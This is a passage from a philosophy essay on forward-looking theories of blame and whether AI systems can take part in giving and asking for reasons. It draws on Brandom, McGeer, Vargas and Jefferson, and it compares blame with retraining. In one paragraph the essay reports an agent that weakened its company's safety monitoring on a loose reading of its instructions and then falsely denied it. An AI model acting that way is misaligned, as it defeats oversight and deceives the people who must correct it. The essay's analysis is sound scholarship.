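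## Taking part in giving and asking for reasons

The sentence that the talking collar produces commits nobody to anything. If the dog eats another lunch the next day, its owner cannot complain that anyone has broken their word. She could if a colleague had apologized for eating her lunch and then done it again, because his apology would have committed him to leaving her food alone. A defender of forward-looking blame can turn this difference into a capacity condition, which requires a fit target of blame to be able to take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. In this practice, speakers make claims, face challenges to them and must defend or withdraw them.

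### A parrot that calls things red

The idea goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, and Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning on it. Brandom explains in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation* that Sellars divided the ability to report what one sees into two parts. The first is responding reliably to differences. Iron does this by rusting in some environments and not in others, and thermostats and land mines do it too. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things and at nothing else, and it would be right as often as a careful person.

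The second part is what a person does with the words. Someone who calls a traffic light red is committed to the light being colored and not green. She can give the color as her reason for braking, and if a passenger insists that the light was amber, she has to defend her claim or drop it. The parrot infers nothing from "red", though people can draw conclusions from its squawk, as they can from a thermometer reading.

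Brandom finds two elements in this second part. One is endorsement, which means committing oneself to a claim and owing reasons for it if asked. Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's authority to make oneself responsible. The other is the claim's connections to other claims that support it, follow from it or conflict with it. The parrot has neither, so the example leaves open whether a speaker could have one without the other.

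Sellars's story of a tie shop illustrates endorsement. John, who works there, learned his color words in daylight. After the shop installs electric lights, he keeps calling blue ties green. Once he discovers this, he still feels inclined to call them green, but he says "It looks green" instead and no longer commits himself to their being green. A thermostat mounted above a hot lamp also makes a systematic error, but it cannot register the heat while withholding judgment about the room's temperature.

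A spam filter is in the same position as the parrot. It puts a message in the junk folder, and the bookkeeper, not the filter, concludes that she need not reply. Campbell's dog classifies things too. Brandom borrows Hegel's observation that an animal takes something as food simply by eating it, and the dog does this with the chops. But it makes no claim about whose lunch they were, so its master has no claim to dispute.

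### Blame that expects a reply

Blame also involves a claim, that someone has done wrong, and the claim has a particular audience. Gary Watson drew attention to this by describing resentment and indignation as forms of moral address. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, sets out the argument that Watson and others have based on it:

1. A responsible agent is someone who is eligible for the role of the person blamed.
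2. Blame is a message addressed to that person.
3. To be eligible as the addressee of a message, someone needs the abilities required to respond to it in the way it calls for.
4. Blame calls for sincere acknowledgment of fault, usually through guilt, apology and amends.
5. So a responsible agent must be able to feel guilt and acknowledge fault.

The second step is that blame is addressed to particular people, unlike a radio broadcast, which is for anyone who listens. If a father tells his children to clean their rooms and their grandmother does it instead, he has not got what he asked for.

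One objection is that people often resent someone without telling anyone. Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anybody sends it, as a "No Trespassing" sign does while it is still in the garage. Resentment counts as a message because it has a function in the same sense that hearts do. Past hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why there are hearts now. Similarly, past resentment often made wrongdoers feel guilty, and their guilt repaired relationships and kept moral communities together. People who grow up in such communities learn to care about morality and therefore to resent wrongdoing.

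This account also gives a new answer to those who see blame as protest. Someone might resent a dictator mainly to affirm her own dignity, but resentment still has the function of getting him to admit his guilt, just as a stapler used to hold a door open is still for fastening paper. The neighbors who denounce a locked thermostat would then be using blame for something other than its function.

The argument is weakest in its evidence that resentment produces guilt. Macnamara admits that there is no specific research on whether resentful faces have this effect, while experiments have found that angry faces cause fear. If resentment persisted because it caused fear, its function would be to frighten people, and a dog could respond fully by cowering. Macnamara can say that resentment has several functions, just as the tongue is for both eating and talking. But the case that producing guilt is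 one of them then rests mostly on everyday experience.

*Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer 2018) gives a more clearly forward-looking account of moral address. When people blame someone, they address him and expect a reply. They call on him to explain or justify what he did, or to admit that he missed a reason and commit to doing better. He may also answer with indignation of his own, because he thinks the accuser is wrong. The two then have to work out what they owe each other, and at least one of them should end up better at noticing moral reasons.

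This develops the view McGeer shares with Philip Pettit that other people's expectations help someone recognize reasons. For McGeer, a responsible agent needs only to be susceptible to such reactions and to experience them as moral address. He need not have been able to see the reason when he acted, as long as others can bring him to see it. The second condition excludes the dog, which may hear only that its owner is angry. It also excludes the thermostat with the speech classifier, unless sorting reproaches from other speech counts as experiencing them as moral address.

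### An empty tank

Paul borrows Ines's car for the weekend and returns it with almost no gas. On Monday it runs out of gas on the way to her job interview. She tells Paul that he left the tank empty and made her miss the interview. He replies that the gauge showed half full, so it must be broken. She points out that on Sunday he texted a friend that he was "driving on fumes". Paul admits that he saw the warning light and was too tired to stop. He apologizes and says he will fill the tank next time.

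| Move | What it commits the speaker to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Paul left the tank empty, could have known it and ought to have filled it | Someone else drove the car afterwards |
| Excuse | The gauge was wrong, and Paul would have bought gas if he had known | The gauge works, or Paul knew anyway |
| Rejoinder | The text is Paul's and means what it seems to mean | Paul was joking, or was driving another car |
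| Apology | Paul did wrong, has no excuse and will fill the tank next time | He returns the car empty again |

Some of the commitments are easy to miss. By blaming the gauge, Paul concedes that people ought to refill a car they borrow, since otherwise he would not need an excuse. He cannot then say that gas is the owner's business without withdrawing that concession. Ines is also committed to more than the facts about the tank. Smith explains in *Gary Watson* that Strawson thought a rational person's resentment fades or softens once she learns of an excuse or a justification. A broken gauge would have excused Paul, and rushing an injured child to the hospital might have justified him. If Ines had kept shouting after he proved either, he would have had a complaint against her.

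Paul might instead have answered that Ines once kept his van for a month and never bought any gas. They would then have been arguing about what friends owe each other, which is the kind of negotiation McGeer has in mind. If Ines forgives him, she is committed too, and cannot bring up the interview in their next quarrel as though he had never apologized.

A manufacturer could add a loudspeaker to the thermostat with the speech classifier so that it plays "Sorry, it won't happen again" after each reproach, but playing the message would not affect anything else the thermostat did. The owner would hear the words of an apology without getting any of the commitments in the last row of the table.

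### Infants, the dead and people who refuse to answer

A baby who cries when her father puts her down gets a response from him, but she has not claimed that he is treating her badly. By the age of three she may say "I didn't mean to", because it worked for her brother. At first this is a little like the parrot's squawk, and she says it even after aiming a cup at her father's head. He asks why she was looking straight at him when she threw it. After many such conversations, she learns that the excuse doesn't work when she did mean to.

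McGeer calls this sort of treatment "proleptic", meaning that it helps to produce the ability it takes for granted. McGeer also regards responsiveness to moral reasons as a skill that people have to different degrees and can lose without feedback from others. So the condition can explain why parents argue with a three-year-old who does not yet fully understand excuses, and why nobody argues with the parrot, which would keep squawking "That's red" however often someone questioned it.

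The dead can no longer defend or withdraw anything, but the condition need only require that they could have answered an accusation while they were alive. A historian can show that a dead general lied in his memoirs, and the general's claim then loses its standing even though he cannot retract it. Blame directed at the dead can also have a living audience that can reply. Angela Smith suggests that people who blame dead slaveholders want the living community to go on acknowledging the wrong.

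People who refuse to answer are an easier case. Hubbs explains in *Answerability without Answers* (2013) that to hold someone answerable is to hold her liable to give reasons that at least purport to justify what she did. She is liable whether or not she gives them. If reporters ask a mayor where the flood relief money went and she walks past without a word, the accusation still stands. A dog cannot refuse to answer for the chops, because it could not answer even if it wanted to.

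A person who rejects the whole practice is a harder case. Robert H. Wallace describes a problem Watson found in Strawson's theory, which seems to restrict responsibility to actual members of the moral community. Someone evil enough to have left that community would then be exempt. Requiring the ability to take part, not the willingness, avoids much of this problem. A torturer who laughs at his victims' accusations may write furious letters from prison about unfair treatment by the guards. He knows how to accuse people and rebut their excuses, but he refuses to let anyone do the same to him. If he could not understand an accusation against himself, he would be more like JoJo, and the disagreement about blaming such people would apply to him too.

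### Making the moves and standing behind them

Unlike the parrot, a language model can tell a user that a scarlet scarf is red and colored and not green. It can also produce Paul's excuse, Ines's reply and several better ones. Brandom explains understanding a claim as a practical ability to tell what supports it, what follows from it and what conflicts with it. By that measure, language models understand a great deal, though they sometimes lose track of these relations when the wording changes.

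But Brandom also thinks moves from words to words are empty unless some words are tied to what speakers perceive. Keshet similarly criticizes models trained only on text, which learn words only through their relations to other words. Models that process images and sound are better connected to the world, though Keshet cites evidence that text still tends to dominate their answers. An AI agent that runs a program and finds it crashes has at least some contact with things outside the conversation.

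The more difficult question is whether a model endorses anything. One view is that playing the role is enough. *Asymmetric Communication* describes accommodating views on which AI systems with complex enough functional organization could in principle have the capacities for moral agency, including normative judgment. Chess gives this some appeal, because a chess program that moves its bishop has really moved it. A defender can say that a model which accuses, excuses and retracts at the right times is likewise really taking part in giving and asking for reasons.

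Poker is a better comparison, because poker players put something at stake. A program can bet, raise and bluff as well as any human, but when it loses, its owner pays. Similarly, a language model may make real moves in an argument while the commitments fall on someone else. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this arrangement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that handles mail for the leader of a research group. If the agent told a journalist about unpublished results, they would make the leader answer for the leak even if she was not at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand. But an employer often has to answer for a human secretary who is also answerable, so the leader's answerability does not prove that the agent has none.

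Keshet argues that a language model has no commitments, because a commitment must mean something to whoever makes it. A woman who thinks she sees a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a room at 18 is malfunctioning, since its reading means something only to the people who use it. In Keshet's view, language models are like the thermometer. On this view, even a model that writes several solutions and selects the most frequent one has not endorsed it as its own conclusion.

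Keshet supports this partly by describing training as a process in which models learn to predict human text and never generate their own. That description is incomplete, because reward training scores the model's own answers. A model's habits therefore depend partly on how its earlier answers were scored, which is not true of a thermometer. This does not prove that the answers mean anything to the model, but it makes the comparison with a thermometer less convincing.

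*Asymmetric Communication* reaches the same conclusion by an almost opposite argument. It holds that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. No test of a model's abilities could reveal such a position, much as no medical examination could reveal that someone is a club's treasurer. People decide whether a model's output counts as correct, and only people are accountable for relying on it, which would remain true even if models became more capable.

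These two arguments support each other less than their shared conclusion suggests. If commitment depends on position, looking for it in how a model computes its next word is pointless, but if it depends on inner meaning, no change in human institutions could supply it.

McGeer, writing about human responsibility, draws a distinction that helps with the argument from position. Whether white knee socks are fashionable depends entirely on the norms of the people who set fashions, so those people cannot all be wrong about it. But color is a property of the socks themselves, and in strange lighting everyone could be wrong about whether they are red. If taking part were like being fashionable, people could admit language models just by changing the rules. *Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems a position in the practice.

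But people could then admit a thermostat too. Suppose a housing law gives each thermostat a bank account. When a tenant complains that her apartment fell below 18 degrees, and the records confirm it, she receives $10 from the thermostat's account. After three complaints, the thermostat loses its certificate. The tenant can challenge the thermostat, penalize it and take away its good standing, but it still doesn't take part in giving and asking for reasons, because it can't do anything with a challenge, such as dispute it, accept it or make one in return. Taking part may require position, but it also requires some abilities, and language models have at least the outward form of them.

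### Stated reasons and real ones

When Paul blamed the gauge, Ines could check it. If it had been broken, repairing it would have prevented another empty tank. A forward-looking theorist needs the reasons a speaker gives to be connected to its behavior in this way. If they are not, refuting them will not improve that behavior.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. In the grid-world experiments, this text did guide the models' actions, even when researchers had inserted it. In the cancer cases, models sometimes wrote down the right step and then decided otherwise, which suggests that the text doesn't always guide what they do. Explanations a model gives afterwards are easier to doubt. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, when two investments were identical, most models strongly favored one position on the list. If a model explained such a choice by praising the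 first investment's steady returns, its explanation would be wrong, because the second had the same returns.

Models have some knowledge of themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* surveys research showing that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that tendency when asked, and that models can predict some of their own behavior. In the most direct test, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and measured how they affected the model's reports about its own state. Lindsey concluded that current models have a limited form of introspection that is highly unreliable and depends on the context.

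*Asymmetric Communication* replies that an accurate self-report is still not a commitment. That seems right, since a fuel gauge can be accurate without being responsible for the fuel. But people can also make commitments without accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because of her accent but sincerely believes he did it because she lacked experience. His colleagues can still hold him to the reason he gave, even though it was false. If the next applicant has the same accent and ten years' experience, then to be consistent he has to hire her or explain why not.

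Much is unclear when the speaker is an AI agent. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, then falsely denied having done so. An employee might also say he thought he had permission. But if he denied the act, his colleagues would want to know whether he had lied, forgotten or misunderstood the question, and their anger would depend on the answer. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation of the agent's conduct. Engineers can reject the agent's denial and investigate, as they would with a faulty gauge, without knowing whether the agent was ever committed to what it said.

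### Promises that end with the conversation

A language model's promise usually lasts only as long as the conversation, because corrections usually don't carry over to the next one. Suppose a user with a nut allergy complains that a model's recipes often don't warn her about nuts. The model promises always to warn her, and does so for the rest of that conversation, but it stops when she starts a new one the next day.

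Forgetting a promise does not usually release anyone from it. A man who forgets that he agreed to feed his neighbor's cat is still bound to feed it, and the neighbor can remind him. Similarly, the user could paste yesterday's promise into today's conversation, and the model would probably accept it. Taking part does not seem to require lasting memory either. A woman who cannot form new memories because of a brain injury can make a cruel remark, hear her sister's objection and apologize within ten minutes. Her sister can properly blame her during that time, even though the woman will have forgotten the apology by evening.

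The difficulty of saying who made the promise may therefore matter more than the model's memory. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once. It may promise one employee to keep a report confidential and promise another to send it to the whole staff. The model cannot keep both promises if both bind it, but if each binds only the conversation in which it was made, neither outlasts that conversation. Companies have a similar problem when two clerks tell customers different things, and they deal with it by keeping records and deciding which clerks may make promises for them.

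Developers can also store a note of the model's promise to warn the user about nuts, which would probably keep the warnings going. But the note would work just as well if the user had typed it as an instruction and the model had never promised anything. If the warnings stopped and she fell ill, she would be more likely to complain to the company than to the model.

Baum and colleagues see a related difficulty with AI agents at work. A manager can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he has misunderstood, but such a conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. They recommend that the person in charge write down the rules, the values and the conditions for referring a decision back to her before the agent starts work, then revise them after inspecting what it did. The research leader would add a rule about unpublished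 results instead of having to rely on her agent's promise to be more careful with journalists, and she would have to answer for the rule if it turned out to be too vague.

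## Whether the added conditions make future benefits redundant

Unlike a parrot, Paul can be held to what he says, so Ines can hold him to his apology for the empty tank. If this capacity, or another of the proposed ones, does separate people from parrots, dogs and thermostats, a theorist can add it to forward-looking blame and escape the overextension objection. But the theorist then has to explain what the future benefits still add to the theory.

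If the capacity alone determines who is a fit target of blame, Paul is one because he can recognize reasons and answer for what he did. A desert theorist could say the same, so the future benefits seem redundant. If the benefits still determine who is a fit target, the capacity matters only as long as blaming those who have it does the most good. If blaming dogs turned out to do more good, the theory would have to count dogs as fit targets, and the capacity condition would seem ad hoc.

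A condition is ad hoc if the only reason for adding it is to avoid an embarrassing result. A theorist could exclude Campbell's dog by adding "and the target must not be a dog", but the purpose of blame would not explain that condition. By contrast, a lifesaving course has a good reason to admit only people who can swim, since non-swimmers could not learn to rescue anyone. The ability to swim determines who is eligible, but the purpose of the course explains why it is required. A forward-looking theorist needs to show that the benefits of blame similarly explain why its targets must have the relevant capacity.

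### Vargas's division of labor

Vargas justifies having a practice of praise and blame by its benefits, because it makes people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them. He uses a separate account, based on the capacity for moral sensitivity, to determine who is a responsible agent. He thinks earlier moral influence theorists tried to explain too much with influence alone, including who is responsible and what they are to blame for.

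John Rawls and H. L. A. Hart had defended punishment in a similar way. On their view, legislators should ask whether the institution does good, while judges should ask only whether the accused broke the law.

The division answers part of the dilemma, because a person's capacity doesn't explain why anyone should blame them. Someone could agree that Paul is able to respond to moral reasons and still wonder why Ines should get angry instead of shrugging. A desert theorist would answer that Paul deserves it. Vargas would answer instead that people who get angry about such things help one another become more considerate.

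Vargas also connects the two parts, since blame cannot have its intended effect on people who lack moral sensitivity. Moral sensitivity therefore has much the same role in his theory as the ability to swim has in the lifesaving course.

### McGeer's justification gap

McGeer objects that the connection is too loose. As Jefferson explains the worry, a practice might do the most good overall if it included some people who fail the separate test of responsibility. They would be proper targets of the practice without being responsible agents, which McGeer calls a "justification gap".

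Suppose 200 people live in an apartment building where residents keep propping open the fire door. Ten of them have a brain condition that prevents them from seeing danger to others as a reason for anything, and nobody can easily tell which ten. If residents rebuke everyone they catch, 120 people become more careful. If they first have to make sure the culprit is morally sensitive, most don't bother, and only 50 people become more careful. Rebuking everyone they catch is therefore the more useful rule, but it also applies to the ten people who are not responsible.

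The residents who rebuke one of the ten are following their rule exactly, and the rule is justified on a view that looks only at the good the practice does. This differs from the mistakes that any practice makes, such as when a court convicts an innocent man and so fails by its own standards.

Vargas admits that a justification for a whole system will allow some bad results if the benefit is large enough. He adds that responsibility is only one part of morality, so a wider moral theory might forbid blaming the ten however useful it is. That is reasonable, but Smart could have added a fairness rule too. That rule, rather than the account of what blame is for, would then protect the ten.

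Vargas can also narrow the gap by adjusting how much moral sensitivity a responsible agent needs, so that the people who pass the test are, as far as possible, the people it is useful to blame. But this invites the objection that the test then adds no information beyond whether blaming someone is useful.

### Whether the test is idle

Vargas's test depends on how someone would have acted in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations. Holroyd points out that the aim of cultivating morally sensitive people determines what proportion is suitable.

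One critic argues that this makes the test useless, because we would have to know whom to blame before we could use it. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether to blame a rowdy boy who disrupts class to impress his friends. She has to ask whether he would have behaved in a suitable proportion of similar situations. To decide what proportion is suitable, she must first find out whether blaming boys like him generally does good. In her experience it does, perhaps because a telling-off makes them look foolish, so she sets the proportion at a level he can meet. She has also found that blame makes pupils from very deprived homes feel more excluded and behave worse, so she interprets the test to exempt them.

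The critic also complains that Vargas reverses the usual order of explanation. People ordinarily think the boy is blameworthy partly because he could have behaved better, but on Vargas's test, he counts as able to behave better because blaming boys like him does good.

The charge of uselessness goes too far. Legislators can set a limit for alcohol in drivers' blood by studying crashes, but a police officer needs only a breath test to enforce it. Vargas's standard could work the same way. Suppose researchers found that blame generally helps people who respond to a friend's distress in at least 8 of 20 similar situations, and does nothing for those who respond less often. Nora responds 15 times and her brother twice, so she meets the standard and he doesn't. Their mother could work this out from knowing them, without knowing what blame would do to either. The teacher also needs a way to decide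 which boys are "like him", and could use their moral sensitivity.

But nobody has done this research, and Vargas gives no number. The complaint about the order of explanation is also harder to answer. If cars became much safer, legislators might raise the alcohol limit, and a driver with the same amount of alcohol in his blood could be over the limit one day and under it the next. Similarly, if psychologists invented a kind of rebuke that helped people who respond in only two of 20 situations, Nora's brother would become a responsible agent without changing. Most people think that whether he could have noticed his friend's distress is a fact about him, but Vargas makes it depend partly on how well blame works on people like him.

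Still, usefulness only determines where the line falls on a scale of moral sensitivity, and an ordinary thermostat is at zero on that scale however useful it is to blame it. Vargas uses this scale because he wants blame to produce better moral agents. Smart wanted better behavior, so he would have had no reason to use it. Requiring moral sensitivity is therefore ad hoc unless there is an independent reason to prefer Vargas's aim. The case of Carl provides one. A pill against violence left him unable to protect a child, whereas people who understand why violence is wrong can also tell when force is needed.

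### McGeer on deserving blame

McGeer closes the gap by defining the capacity to include openness to blame. On this view, responsible agents are those whom other people's reactions can make more sensitive to moral reasons.

McGeer argues for this partly by criticizing theories that rely on what someone would have done in similar situations. Suppose a driver looks for cyclists at 99 turns out of 100, but fails to look at the hundredth and knocks one down. If she is responsible because she has a stable disposition to notice cyclists, her failure looks like an unlucky glitch. McGeer thinks such a driver seems to deserve consolation more than condemnation.

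On McGeer's own view, someone who tells the driver "you could have done otherwise" is mainly urging her to do better. The speaker also credits her with the potential to do better and, by saying so, helps her fulfill it. McGeer accordingly reinterprets desert, holding that wrongdoers deserve blame because they need feedback from others to remain moral agents, and withholding it would fail to respect them as persons.

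This makes future benefits part of what it is to be responsible, so they are not redundant. But it turns deserving blame into something like being entitled to good coaching. The cyclist may agree that the driver needs feedback and still think that she deserves his anger because she broke his leg. McGeer concedes that traditional theorists mean something else by desert, but thinks this notion is worth having in its own right.

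### Approval and moral sensitivity

*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (Gogoshin 2023) asks whether people who are sensitive to others' reactions will do the right things for the wrong reasons. Suppose a town councilor named Lena votes for wheelchair ramps because her friends would despise her if she didn't. She then moves to a town where her new friends laugh at ramps as a waste of money, and she votes against building them. In both towns she is sensitive to her friends' reactions but not to the needs of people who use wheelchairs.

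Gogoshin finds McGeer's answer sophisticated, and grants that it takes into account that moral knowledge is social and moral motivation is fragile. But Gogoshin thinks the answer fails because McGeer redefines moral sensitivity to fit what blame can produce, and overlooks people's capacity for genuine moral sensitivity.

McGeer can reply that Lena does not meet the condition that people experience blame as moral address. Lena fears contempt and may not hear any claim about what she owes to people in wheelchairs. This reply covers Lena, but not people who take a mistaken accusation seriously as a moral one. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) examines street gangs and online communities of incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, as social environments that undermine moral agency. When the others accuse a new gang member of disloyalty for refusing to beat up a rival, he may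 feel deep shame, which is a response to moral address but makes him worse.

Holroyd notices a related gap in the view that McGeer developed with Pettit. It is unclear whether the audience must be one that a person can realistically expect to face, or whether an imagined one also counts. The gang member might imagine what his grandmother would say. But he would need some reason to listen to her and not to the gang, and recognizing that reason seems to require the sensitivity that an audience was supposed to give him.

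Gogoshin's remedy is to admit that a person can be a responsible agent without genuine moral sensitivity. Gogoshin's 2025 dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, treats moral autonomy, rather than responsibility, as the true benchmark of moral agency. A forward-looking theorist cannot accept this so easily. If blame only improves behavior, its benefit is the one Smart described, which dogs can provide too, and the requirement of moral sensitivity would again be ad hoc.

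Gogoshin's case is weaker, however, against a theory that relies on likely benefits. In the 2021 paper, Gogoshin objects that blame's indirect influence on moral sensitivity cannot guarantee results, but a forward-looking theorist doesn't need a guarantee. A piano teacher can't directly make a pupil musical either, but years of practising scales may help. Gogoshin agrees that praise and blame are necessary for moral development, because they teach people what others expect and help them learn to regulate themselves. The disagreement is then partly about how often people develop beyond this, and why. Gogoshin suspects that those who do are helped by other things, such as institutional support and material conditions that not everyone has.

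### Jefferson's definition and its costs

Jefferson defines a responsible agent as someone whose moral agency other people can develop or maintain by holding that person responsible. This defines the capacity in terms of the benefit, much as soil is called fertile if crops will grow in it. The capacity therefore does not make the benefit redundant, just as the soil's fertility does not make the crops irrelevant.

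The definition allows some rebukes to fail, but it exempts anyone who could not be improved by anyone's blame. Jefferson accepts that psychopaths are not morally responsible if they really cannot learn to care about moral considerations. Other people can still call them callous, restrain them and threaten them with penalties, and a court may hold them legally responsible. But they can't reasonably expect a psychopath to acknowledge that he did wrong. Jefferson thinks such exemptions will be very rare, because nearly everyone responds to blame to some degree.

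Vargas, answering McGeer, objects that blame sometimes seems appropriate even when it cannot influence the wrongdoer. Suppose a landlord has spent thirty years teaching himself not to care what his tenants think, and has completely succeeded. On Jefferson's definition, he stops being responsible when he succeeds. Vargas can more easily blame him, either because the landlord still has enough moral sensitivity to pass the test or because he is responsible for destroying that sensitivity.

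On Jefferson's view, the dead are no longer blameworthy, but condemning them can still be useful. Some living people behave better because they care how others will remember them, and people who condemn a dead tyrant strengthen their own commitment to acting differently. Jefferson allows that the people condemning the tyrant may feel real outrage. But this brings back a version of McGeer's gap, since condemning someone who is no longer a responsible agent still benefits the practice.

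The same thing can happen with the living, because Jefferson counts the effects of blame on everyone who takes part in the practice. The schoolmaster might blame Tommy, who cannot learn from it, in order to impress the importance of homework on the rest of the class. Tommy would become a tool for other people's moral development. Jefferson considers four ways to respond:

- accept that blaming Tommy is justified if others benefit enough;
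- stop counting benefits to anyone except the person blamed;
- insist that only responsible agents are fit targets, whatever the benefit to others;
- deny that blaming people who are not responsible makes anyone else a better moral agent.

Jefferson chooses the last two. The example is severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak, have other mental disabilities and attack their families under stress. Their families may have to restrain them, but treating them as fully blameworthy would make nobody morally better, and it would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of what moral agency requires.

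That is convincing about the teenagers but less so about Tommy. His classmates may not know that he is unable to learn, and seeing him in trouble might make them more conscientious. So the rule that only responsible agents are fit targets of blame has to protect him. Jefferson defends the rule by pointing out that someone can explain responsibility by its effects without judging everything else by effects. But then Tommy's right not to be blamed is what protects him, as it would be on many theories of desert.

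Benefits help explain why the schoolmaster should blame the lazy boy and not a hardworking pupil. As *Does Accountability Require Agency?* points out, something has probably gone wrong in the agency of a person involved in a harm, and responsibility practices can help that person avoid similar harms. Someone who was not involved needs no such help. A theory that counted only good consequences in general would have more trouble explaining why the schoolmaster should not blame the hardworking pupil.

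A reader of Jefferson's paper suggested another difficult case, a person of great moral wisdom who cannot develop further but still occasionally does wrong. The definition seems to exempt this person. Jefferson answers that anyone who does an avoidable wrong has something left to learn, and that other people can help. If the person fails only in extremely demanding situations, blame would be unwarranted anyway. This is plausible for human beings, who seldom outgrow the need for criticism, but someone might build a machine that doesn't need it.

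### Lantern and Plumb

Suppose an AI system called Lantern dispatches ambulances and has every capacity that philosophers have proposed as a condition for blame. It recognizes moral reasons, usually acts on them, and can answer accusations and make its own. One night it sends the nearest ambulance to a man with a sprained wrist in a rich neighborhood, where people complain about waiting, instead of to a woman with chest pains across town, and it knows this is wrong. Within a second, an internal review finds the fault and cuts the chance of a repetition from 10 percent to 1 percent. This would happen whether or not anyone blamed Lantern, so blame improves nothing, and nobody else would learn anything from it.

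Plumb, by contrast, schedules visits to elderly people and has no understanding of right and wrong. When someone sends it an angry message, it does less of whatever the message describes, and the change lasts. A daughter writes that it was disgraceful to leave her father alone for three days, and Plumb stops leaving any client alone for that long. If she had written that it was disgraceful to waste visits on old men, Plumb would have cut those visits just as readily. Its users happen to be decent people, so their anger has made it very reliable.

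| Theory | Lantern: has the capacity, gains nothing from blame | Plumb: lacks the capacity, improves when blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Schlick and Smart | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Vargas | Responsible, if it responds to moral considerations often enough | Not responsible |
| McGeer | Unclear, since it understands blame but does not need it | Not responsible |
| Jefferson | Not responsible, unless its review counts as holding itself responsible | Not responsible |
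| Gogoshin (2021) | Responsible, if it reliably follows moral norms | Responsible, if it reliably follows moral norms |
| Desert | Responsible, if it acted freely and knowingly | Not responsible |

Vargas, McGeer and Jefferson all exclude Plumb, even though blaming it works better than blaming most people. A defender of the moral influence theory might say that this is unfair, given Plumb's excellent record. But that record depends on who happens to write to Plumb, and a month of messages from cruel users would ruin it.

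Jefferson's definition might seem to admit Plumb if another ten years of angry messages would give it moral understanding, since people could then develop its moral agency by getting angry with it. Jefferson can reply that people who get angry at something with no moral understanding are only conditioning it, not yet holding it responsible. This fits what Jefferson says about one-year-olds. But it means that a system must already have some moral understanding before anyone can hold it responsible, and the prospect of future benefit is no substitute.

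Lantern is a harder case for Jefferson. The woman's husband is unlikely to be satisfied by the explanation that Lantern is not responsible because it corrects itself so well. If a human dispatcher had done the same thing and privately resolved never to do it again, the husband would still have a complaint against her. Jefferson can answer that people also hold themselves responsible, through guilt, and that Lantern's review might be a form of this. Lantern would then be a responsible agent whom others do not need to blame. But if the review is more like a spelling check and involves no self-reproach, the definition exempts Lantern, even though it knew just as well that it was doing wrong.

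Vargas can count Lantern as responsible, because its capacity does not depend on whether a particular rebuke helps. His difficulty is with a society made up entirely of systems like Lantern, where blame would never improve anybody and he would see no reason to have the practice. A desert theorist would still think the systems deserved blame when they did wrong. It would even be unclear whether they were responsible agents on Vargas's test, since a "suitable" proportion is the one that makes blame most useful, and in this society no proportion would make it useful.

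## Direct modification of AI systems as a rival to blame

Lantern corrects itself before anyone can blame it. Most real AI systems need people to correct them, but the companies that run them have more powerful tools than criticism. They can retrain a system, edit its weights or instructions, restrict what it is allowed to do, or roll it back to an earlier version. A forward-looking theorist could use this fact to exempt AI systems from blame without adding a capacity condition:

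1. The improvement that blame brings justifies it only if no better means to the same improvement is available.
2. A better means is always available for AI systems, because somebody can retrain, edit, restrict or roll them back.
3. So the improvement that blame brings never justifies blaming AI systems.

The argument against blaming AI systems when direct modification works better has the same form as the argument against scolding dogs when treats work better. The argument about AI looks stronger, because developers can restore a system to an earlier state, which no trainer can do with a dog.

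### What it takes to dominate blame

A "better means" than blame could be an available alternative that is better on balance, or one that is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in at least one. In the second case, the alternative would dominate blame. A fast train dominates a slow one if it leaves at the same time and costs the same. If the fast train costs $40 more, most passengers may still prefer it, but a student with a free afternoon can sensibly take the slow one.

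An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. A pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Each week the model gives 5,000 answers about medicines that people shouldn't combine with alcohol, and 20 percent of those answers omit the warning. One customer notices an omission and tells the model that it was careless. She then asks about two more such medicines, and the chance that each answer omits the warning has dropped to 2 percent. Her criticism prevents an average of 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 missing warnings.

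The developers could fine-tune the model instead, which would change every copy and cut the rate of missing warnings from 20 percent to 1 percent. That would prevent 5,000 × 0.19 = 950 missing warnings a week. But suppose fine-tuning also raises the error rate in the model's other 200,000 weekly answers from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. That would add 600 mistakes a week.

| | Criticism in one conversation | Fine-tuning |
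|---|---|---|
| Missing warnings prevented | 0.36 in all | 950 a week |
| New mistakes elsewhere | None | 600 a week |
| Time before it takes effect | Seconds | Two days |

Fine-tuning is better on balance if a missing warning is as bad as one of the new mistakes, but not if the new mistakes are on average more than about 1.6 times as bad (950 / 600 ≈ 1.58). It does not dominate criticism in either case, because it is slower and has side effects that criticism lacks.

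Restricting the model might come closer. The chain could block it from discussing these medicines and show customers a printed leaflet instead. That would reach everyone, leave the model's other answers unchanged and take perhaps an hour, which is still too slow to help a customer who is about to drink wine.

Even if a restriction took effect at once, the first premise would still be flawed, because it treats blame and modification as alternatives. A dentist can treat a toothache better than a painkiller can, but someone in pain on Sunday night can still take a painkiller. Similarly, the customer can criticize the model now and the developers can fine-tune it on Thursday. Her complaint may even alert them to the fault, since most of the 1,000 customers who get no warning each week won't know that one is missing.

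### How well the two methods work

Criticism within a conversation is fairly effective. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints users had made in real conversations with chatbots. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without showing them the complaints. The larger model fixed the problem 70 percent of the time without the complaint and 89 percent with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 percent.

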